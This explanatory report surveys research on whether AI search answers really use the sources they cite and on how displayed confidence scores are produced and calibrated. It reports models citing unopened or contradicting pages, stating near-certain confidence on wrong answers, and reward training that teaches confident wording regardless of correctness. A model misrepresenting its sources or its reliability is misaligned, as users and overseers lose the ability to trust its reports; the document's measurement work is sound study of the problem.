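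Deleting a source and watching for changes can also miss a source the model used. If a second passage contains the same fact, or the model remembers it, the answer stays the same. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) describe an example where one cited source had little influence on the output while seven uncited ones affected it. They switched off the deletion test in their full run of 7,405 questions because of its cost, so they can't say how often this happens overall.

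In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran each question through Llama-3.1-8B twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. An important step was matching names that appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda". The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited. Strengthening the parts responsible for citing restored over 90% of missing citations and left the answers almost unchanged.

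Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model's decision to cite can come from a process that runs parallel to the one producing the answer. That would explain why planted words are so effective. But the study tested only one small model with very short documents, and matching names is also a sensible way to recognize a relevant document.

### Pages that the system never opened

All of these experiments used models that are small or old by current standards. For newer systems, the available evidence comes from activity logs. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett used four sets of research questions and counted how many of the pages cited in the resulting reports the system had opened.

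| Model with web search | Share of cited links opened, range over four question sets |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sol 5.6 | 16–30% |
| OpenAI's Luna 5.6 | 9–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1–3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2–2.3% |

A model may still have used the extract that came with the search results. Luna's extracts had a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words, so they would usually have left out a qualification further down the page. The figures for the Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so outsiders can't tell how much of each page the model received. The low rates show that we can't assume a system has opened every page it cites, but they don't prove that these citations are unfaithful.

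### The same question, different citations

If an answer depended on a particular set of sources, one might expect the same question to produce the same citations each time. For *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times on 27 April 2026. They compared each pair of reports using the Jaccard index, which is the number of links the two reports share divided by the number of different links across both. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no links in common.

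The median overlap in citations was just over 0.01. The reports typically cited 79 pages each, so two reports shared only one or two links. The organizations, products and other names they mentioned overlapped more, with a median of 0.12. The study covers one product and one question, and it counts two addresses for the same document as different sources.

Shorter answers vary less. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (March 2026) compared the websites cited in repeated runs and found a typical overlap of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. An overlap of 0.30 between two lists of equal length means that slightly under half the websites recur. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found average overlaps of 0.32 to 0.43 for runs within 24 hours on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Mode.

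Changes to the web explain little of this. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked ChatGPT the same 100 questions over six days in July. The overlap in cited websites was 0.304 between requests made on the same occasion and 0.279 between different days. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells such measurements, but the result agrees with the other studies.

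Much of the variation arises before the model chooses what to cite. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 80 questions 20 times each on two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant). The pages retrieved in any two runs overlapped by only about 0.30, and over 40% of the pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs.

Citations that change when a question is repeated can still be faithful, since each answer may have drawn on the pages retrieved for it. But a new list of sources doesn't independently confirm the first answer, because the same model, with the same memory, wrote both. A source's absence from the second list also isn't evidence against it.

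### Does faithfulness matter to the reader?

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two purposes of attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports an output, while contributive attribution identifies what influenced the output, which in that literature usually means a piece of training data. Readers of AI answers may want either.

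Someone who only wants to know whether the Port Ellery ferry cut its winter crossings by 40% needs corroboration. If the operator's annual report confirms the cut, the report is good evidence regardless of where the model got the figure. Faithfulness can make an answer worse. In the 1967 iPhone example, the model used its sources faithfully and repeated their error, while a model that relied on its memory would have been right.

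Readers who infer from a citation how the system reached its answer need the system to have actually used the source. Suppose the operator corrects the cut in its report from 40% to 30%. A system that relies on the report will change its answer, but one that relies on memory may keep saying 40% and cite the corrected report, much as Qwen2.5-7B gave a date for the Seljuk Empire from memory and cited passages that contradicted it. Readers who had checked the citation before the correction would have no reason to check it again.

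How the system found a source can matter even to someone who opens every link, because a search for pages that agree with a finished sentence may miss pages that disagree. The annual report would still be good evidence for the cut, but a blog post found this way would be much weaker evidence.

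## Where does a displayed confidence score come from?

A label such as "95% confident" doesn't show how the product arrived at the number. At least five methods can produce such a score, and they measure different things, so the same answer can receive very different scores.

### One answer, five scores

Suppose someone asks when the invented Port Ellery ferry began running, and the model answers "1962". The methods might score that answer as follows.

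| Source of the score | How the product gets it | Invented score | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Multiply the probabilities the model gave to "196" (90%) and "2" (60%) | 54% | Very little, but the product needs access to the probabilities |
| Written percentage | Ask the model to add a figure | 95% | A few more words |
| Agreement | Ask ten times and count how often the answer is 1962 | 70% | Nine more answers |
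| Separate grader | Have a second model compare the answer with a local history page | 88% | At least one more model call |
| Hedging word | Convert "It probably began in 1962" into a range | 55–80% | Research into how people understand "probably" |

Word probabilities measure how likely the model was to write that exact text. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probability of each piece of text, given everything before it, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones, even when they are right. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found word probabilities better calibrated there than agreement, hedging words or written percentages. In free text, hedging words did slightly better than word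 probabilities. Makers of commercial models often don't give developers access to the probabilities.

Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer. It counts "in 1962" and "since 1962" as the same answer, which is one reason agreement can be higher than the probability of a single wording. A model that keeps making the same mistake also gets a high score.

Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a confidence score based on ten repeated answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B. But that confidence score is the number of the ten answers that match the answer key, which a product doesn't have. A score based only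 on how many of the answers agree with each other would have a lower AUROC.

A separate grader's score measures whatever its developers set it up to assess. In the ferry example, the grader checks whether a web page supports the date, so its 88% doesn't account for the possibility that the page is wrong. Ma and colleagues tried another kind of grader, a small network that used statistics from the model's text generation to predict whether an answer was right. Its average AUROC on maths problems was only 0.58.

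Hedging words need numerical values before anyone can compare them with numbers. Terranova and colleagues asked speakers of seven languages to give a lower and an upper limit for the confidence that each hedged answer expressed. The English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher values than speakers of the other five languages did. Some researchers instead fix the meanings in advance. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines "Likely" as 60–70% and "Highly likely" as 80–90%, but a reader who sees only "likely" wouldn't know the range.

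### Why so many written percentages are 90, 95 or 100

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models roughly 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model had to give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Most common score | Answers with that score | Answers with one of the three most common scores | Different scores used |
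|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |

The scores the models gave most often were too high. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it scored 95, and Gemini on 79% of those it scored 100. Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so readers learned almost nothing from a score of 100. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. If all these figures described a single set of answers, the AUROC couldn't be much above 0.6. The figures are averages over three question sets, which may explain part of the difference. The clustering of scores doesn't depend on the AUROC.

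Unusual scales didn't remove the preference for round numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 permitted values are multiples of five, but GPT-5.2 gave one 58% of the time. Nearly 9% of its scores were well outside the permitted range, as were 18% of Gemini's. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' scores still clustered near the top and became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

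A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh, older one. Dai and Wang use an efficiency ratio, which is 1 when the scores capture all the available information about which answers are right. Switching to the 0–20 scale raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. However, the ratio depends on dividing the scores into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale. GPT-5.2's most common score, 95, is exactly one of those cut-offs, so some of the gain may come from answers moving between the high and low groups when the scale changes.

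Dai and Wang suggest that the models tend to produce numbers that were common in their training text. The clustering doesn't seem to come from reward training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same clustering before and after such training, even when the reward depended on the accuracy of the stated confidence. Readers should therefore not give much weight to the difference between 92% and 95%.

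### What happens inside the model

A model asked for a confidence percentage could make a new estimate or draw on something it computed earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026), mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, and it chose one of ten confidence phrases. This kind of model processes text in order, so its internal state at the line break right after the answer can't depend on later instructions.

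When the researchers added a pattern typical of high-confidence answers to that internal state, the stated confidence rose. Adding a low-confidence pattern lowered it. Copying the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered it, although the question and answer stayed the same. Making the same changes one position later had no effect.

In another test, the researchers blocked the model's access to the question and answer while it wrote the score. This changed about 10% of scores, no more than in a control test. Blocking access to the line break after the answer changed about 21%. The model had apparently formed an evaluation right after the answer and retrieved it later.

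Word probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state after the answer explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than word probabilities, but it was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for word probabilities.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) examined what a model's stated confidence predicts. Eight models, including GPT-4o and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model decided whether to show its answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Word probabilities predicted both about equally well.

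A gap like this could arise mechanically: if a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict whether it answers almost perfectly, however poorly it tracks the truth. To test this, Kumaran took the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that word probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether a model would answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

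This test works only if word probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about whether an answer is right. It also can't distinguish readiness to commit to an answer from a mistaken estimate of its correctness. If the model's internal estimate is too high for a wrong answer, the model will probably both state high confidence and show the answer to the user.

The March and June findings are compatible. The March experiments show when the model forms its evaluation and that word probabilities explain little of it. The June experiments show that this evaluation predicts whether the model will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In Gemma 4 31B, the internal state right after the answer predicted the decision to keep or change it with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. The March paper's phrase "sophisticated self-evaluation" is therefore easy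 to misread as a claim about accuracy.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) similarly finds that the part of the model that produces the confidence figure responds to the answer the model has given, but largely not to whether that answer is right. A model may also contain useful information that doesn't reach the written number. In Cacioli's test, Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.55. A simple classifier using the model's internal state reached 0.84.

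### Why training for reward can raise confidence

In one common form of reward training, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If confident wording raises the score, the language model learns to use it.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model scored plain statements highest, with an average of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with added expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedged statements. The human raters also disliked hedges, but they didn't favour expressions of certainty.

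In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, even when the answer was poor. Leng and colleagues also compared two language models before and after training on human preferences, and found that their stated confidence was concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards. Training the reward model to prefer low confidence on poor answers reduced this overconfidence, which suggests that its original preference was a cause. These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

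For maths and code, developers often use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fan and colleagues point out that this reward ignores stated confidence. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model adds "20%" or "99%", so training doesn't correct overconfidence. This explains why overconfidence can persist, but not why confidence would rise.

The reason for a rise is clearer for word probabilities. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, and the model can then give equally high probabilities to its answers on questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that the best strategy under this reward puts all the probability on a single text. But spreading it over several right answers would earn just as much, so the proof shows only that the reward doesn't prevent such concentration.

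In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, average confidence, measured from word probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. For the percentages the model wrote, average calibration error over five sets of maths problems fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy improved. But their AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so they became almost useless for finding errors.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed an open model, Tülu 3 8B, through successive stages of training. The model made 258 confident errors after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences and 852 after training with correctness rewards. The supporting measurements again concern word probabilities. Such a rise can also occur without rewards. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that training on example answers raised word probabilities for most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved, while scores based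 on agreement tended to become too low.

Further training can improve the calibration of written confidence. Terranova and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. After tuning, written percentages and hedging words were better calibrated, but word probabilities and agreement were worse calibrated. The direct evidence that reward training raises stated confidence therefore comes mainly from training on human preferences.

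The effect also depends on how the reward treats confidence. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q. If the reward is q for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected value is p × q. The model then does best by always stating 100%. The Brier score instead penalizes the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

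expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This penalty is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of reward schemes and found that those designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence tended to produce it.

### What makers say their scores mean

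Products also display scores that don't estimate whether the answer is right, such as the match and relevance scores from Microsoft and Amazon described earlier. Google's interface for developers has a confidence field for citations. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* defines it as a list of scores from 0 to 1, where a higher score means greater confidence that a reference supports the claim. The score doesn't measure whether the claim is true. As of October 2026, according to Google's documentation, the list is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later, and developers should ignore it.

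At least one developer relied on these scores to audit answers and filter out weak references. In *gemini‑2.0 suddenly drops confidenceScore when grounding with a data store ?*, Quentin_Lior (2025) reported on a Google forum that the scores had disappeared from Gemini 2.0 Flash on 4 May 2025. Google's support team confirmed a bug, and a fix followed on 19 May. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned the scores at the time, so they disappeared from the 2.5 models later. An application that hides references scoring below 0.7 might now hide all of them or none, depending on how its code handles an empty list.

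The same documentation describes another score, from 0 to 1, for how likely a Google search is to help answer the user's prompt. The system uses this score to decide whether to search. If a developer displayed a score of 0.97 as "97% confident", users would think it rated the answer rather than the usefulness of a search.

A retrieval match score or a grader's score is mislabelled if it is presented as the chance that an answer is right, even if it accurately measures what its developers intended. Before showing a match score of 97 as "97% confident", the product's maker would need to check how often answers with that score are right.

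## Does a stated confidence match how often the system is right?

To test a model's stated confidence, researchers need questions with known answers. The model answers each question and gives a confidence level, and a person or a program marks the answers. The researchers then group the answers by stated confidence and make a reliability table, which compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right.

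A request for a confidence score should explain what the numbers mean. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) told models that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. They scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions.

### Three measures, one invented table

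Suppose a travel chatbot answers 100 questions about ferries and only ever states one of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

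ECE = (50 × 15 + 30 × 10 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 11.5 points, or 0.115

The chatbot is overconfident in the top two groups and underconfident in the third, and ECE counts both as errors. Subtracting the chatbot's overall accuracy (74%) from its average confidence (83.5%) gives a smaller gap of 9.5 points, because the underconfident group offsets some of the overconfidence.

The Brier score needs no groups, because it averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome over all the answers. A right answer at 95% adds (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The three groups add up to 9.125, 6.6 and 4.6, so:

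Brier score = (9.125 + 6.6 + 4.6) / 100 = 0.203

A perfect score is 0, and a system that always states 50% gets 0.25.

AUROC, the measure of discrimination, compares the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one and counts ties as half. The table's 74 right and 26 wrong answers form 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 787 of them, and 680 are ties, so the AUROC is (787 + 340) / 1,924 = 0.59, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

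A second chatbot also gets 74 of the 100 questions right but labels every answer "74%". Its calibration error is zero, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Its Brier score is 0.192, which is better than the first chatbot's 0.203. Yet someone with time to check twenty answers would find seven errors in the first chatbot's least confident twenty, but only about five in a random twenty from the second.

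The first chatbot's scores are useful, but the percentages don match how often it is right. If its developers changed 95% to 80%, 80% to 70% and 60% to 65%, the calibration error would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.189, slightly better than the second chatbot's. The AUROC would still be 0.59, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which would not change. A vendor that reports only one of these measures can therefore hide a serious weakness.

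Many developers don't report calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found none in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some. Most of the available measurements for recent models therefore come from outside researchers.

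### Six models and a folder of financial documents

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one model from each of six companies in September. The models answered 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial and insurance documents, such as whether a fund's rules on a given date allowed a certain investment. Each model searched a folder of documents itself and answered every question three times, with a confidence from 0 to 100. In the "clean" version, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. The "buried" version added many irrelevant ones.

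Sánchez published reliability tables for all six models. The last two columns below apply the ECE formula to those tables.

| Model | Clean answers stated at 90–100 | Their average confidence | Share right | ECE, clean (points) | ECE, buried (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% | 15.6 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 122 of 122 | 99.9 | 85.2% | 14.7 | 21.0 |
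| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 104 of 117 | 97.6 | 85.6% | 13.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 105 of 123 | 94.4 | 95.2% | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8% | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 98 of 123 | 94.8 | 92.9% | 3.0 | 7.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 whether or not its answer was right, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Sánchez contrasts it with Fable 5, which was close to calibrated on the clean documents. The models from Alibaba and Zhipu did about as well as Fable 5.

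Even these three were well calibrated mainly in the top group. Only 65% of Fable 5's 20 clean answers in the 80–89 group were right. Across all six models and both versions of the folder, 63% of the answers in that group were right (94 of 149). For these models on this task, an answer scored 85 was much more likely to be wrong than the small gap between 85 and 95 suggests.

Every model was less well calibrated when the evidence was buried. In that version, 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence, which was 80 or above for 120 of them. No model declined to answer.

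The marking probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The program looked for the expected text and could reject "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". A version that accepted such variants changed 46 of roughly 1,470 verdicts from wrong to right. A broader review, still provisional, cut the share of wrong answers given with a confidence of 80 or above from 72% to about 50%. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol had 21 answers marked wrong on the clean documents, and 19 of them would have to be marking errors for its stated confidence of 98.5 to be accurate.

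### Fifteen models and one volunteer

In July, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. A volunteer with internet access answered each question once, with a one-minute limit per question. The table shows some of the results.

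| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Two models beat the volunteer on the Brier score by only 0.002, less than the models' own scores varied between runs. The volunteer had the lowest calibration error. Right answers given with high confidence improve a Brier score, so the models' higher accuracy probably accounts for their lead. The comparison included only one volunteer, so it can't show how people in general would do.

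A system that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models in the table did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of them, even though it got 69% of the questions right, because it stated such high confidence in its wrong answers.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe as underconfidence. But if nobody could know the answers, a model should have been right only about a quarter of the time. The answer options may therefore have contained clues, in which case part of the measured error comes from the questions.

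### Forecasts about unsolved mathematics

A model can also state how likely it is to succeed before it starts. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested such predictions in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026). In August, they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty.

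The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 open problems, with proofs that a computer checked step by step. The model's own probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

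On average, the model stated a 61.7% chance of being right, but it was right 10.3% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored better on both measures. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof.

The AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts did help to show which problems were worth trying first. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise, though, because it is based on only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and even that range assumes the problems were independent, although several of the solved ones were closely related.

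The design also made overconfidence likely because the model picked the problems. Anyone who picks tasks because they look solvable will tend to pick ones they have underestimated. Every forecast had to be at least 50%, so the results don't cover problems that the model would have rated below 50%.

### When confidence points the wrong way

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) reports a test in which confidence was mostly useless even for ranking answers. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 each wrote a few sentences about happiness. Six models had to match the texts to the writers' ages and genders and state their confidence. The 17-year-old had written the most formal text, and most of the models often attributed it to an adult.

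The first two columns of figures below come from the basic version of the task. The third shows the correlation between confidence and being right across four versions. A value of +1 would be a perfect match, 0 would mean no relationship, and a negative value would mean that confidence was higher in wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
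| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, confidence had no detectable relationship to whether an answer was right. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o gave higher confidence scores when they were wrong, so a company that sent only their low-confidence answers for review would have checked the answers that were more likely to be right. GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the invented chatbot that always states 74%, because its average confidence almost equalled its accuracy but its scores didn't help to find its mistakes.

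Lee rightly calls this a case study. The 3,225 scored responses all concern the same three texts, so a model that misreads one repeats the same error hundreds of times, and the statistical tests of the correlations treat those repetitions as separate evidence. The set of texts also runs against the usual association between formal writing and age, so a model that relies on that association will be most confident where it is misled. The negative correlations show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary questions.

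### Why the results differ so much

Task difficulty explains a good deal of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Sánchez also gave five of the models a simple chart-reading quiz, on which GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 and was right 97.1% of the time. On the clean documents it stated 98.5 and was right 82.9% of the time, and on the buried ones it stated 97.7 and was right 78.9% of the time. Its stated confidence hardly changed as the tasks got harder, so it went from almost perfectly calibrated on the quiz to 19 points overconfident on the buried documents.

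People have long been observed to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to state how likely the prediction was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the real probabilities from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% when the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose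 as the margin widened, but by less than the real probability did.

The same effect shows up in the two models that beat the volunteer. An encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, lists results from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 45.9% of the time and had a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34.4% of the time with an error of 46%. Scale AI, which publishes the results, uses a root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. But no gap can exceed 100 points, so a root-mean-square error of 50% implies an average gap of at least 25 points, about three times what Gemini had in July. Faulty answer keys may account for some of this, because a model looks overconfident when its right answers are marked wrong. The research organization FutureHouse suggested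 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

Answer options make a question easier. When Lee removed the age labels and asked for an open-ended estimate of the youngest writer's age, Fable 5 was close enough in 26% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 17% and DeepSeek V4 in none. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on multiple choice would be badly overconfident here unless its confidence fell as sharply as its accuracy. Long answers are also harder to score, because a report with forty statements is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard how to define confidence and correctness for such text as an open problem.

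The evidence on how a prompt's wording affects stated confidence is mixed. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that short remarks expressing criticism or approval, placed before the question, raised the stated confidence of older open models without a matching change in their word probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026) tried four paraphrases of the same request on GPT-4o mini and found only slight changes in calibration. Neutral rewording may therefore matter less than the tone of the conversation, though neither result covers a current model.

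How word probabilities are measured can change whether they look better or worse than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the two scores for five small open models on four question sets. It kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when measuring its probability. With only the question before the answer, word probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. With the original request before it, they reached 0.757. This change clearly reversed which score ranked answers better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

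Calibration also varies with the user's language. Terranova and colleagues found models better calibrated in English than in the other six languages they studied, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages. The ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for word probabilities, whereas in English the two were about equal. On a second task, reasoning about pairs of sentences, the difference was small. A calibration figure measured in English may therefore be a poor guide to calibration in other languages.

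Models also differ on the same questions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the models that reason step by step before answering averaged an ECE of 0.037 on the lifespan questions, compared with 0.150 for the others. A newer model isn't necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score in July, behind older models from the same company.

### Groups and small samples

Calibration error depends on how researchers group the answers. If all 100 of the invented travel chatbot's answers went into a single group, its ECE would fall from 11.5 to 9.5 points, because the underconfident answers would cancel out some of the overconfident ones. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that wider groups can hide miscalibration but never add to it. But very narrow groups each contain too few answers for a reliable percentage.

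Expected calibration error (ECE) is more sensitive to the number of groups when confidence scores are clustered. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) calculated the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and found that going from 10 groups to 20 changed the result by about 13% of its value. Most of the model's scores were 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a group boundary moved many answers at once. The Brier score avoids this problem, but it mixes calibration with accuracy and discrimination.

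Small groups give unreliable results even when the boundaries are sensible. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 20 answers at 86% confidence, the share it got right would typically differ from 86% by about 8 points through chance alone. Fable 5's shortfall in the 80–89 group was 21 points, which looks too large for chance. But its 20 answers in that group include repeated attempts at the same questions, so they provide less information than answers to 20 different questions. Chance also raises ECE, because gaps in either direction count as error, so even a perfectly calibrated system will usually show some calibration error in a short test.

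### From the benchmark to the product

A system that is calibrated on a benchmark can be miscalibrated in a product, because users ask different questions. Suppose that half of a benchmark is easy, with 95% of answers right, and half is hard, with 65% right. A system that always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that benchmark. If 80% of users' questions are hard, accuracy falls to 71% and the stated confidence is 9 points too high, even though the system hasn't changed.

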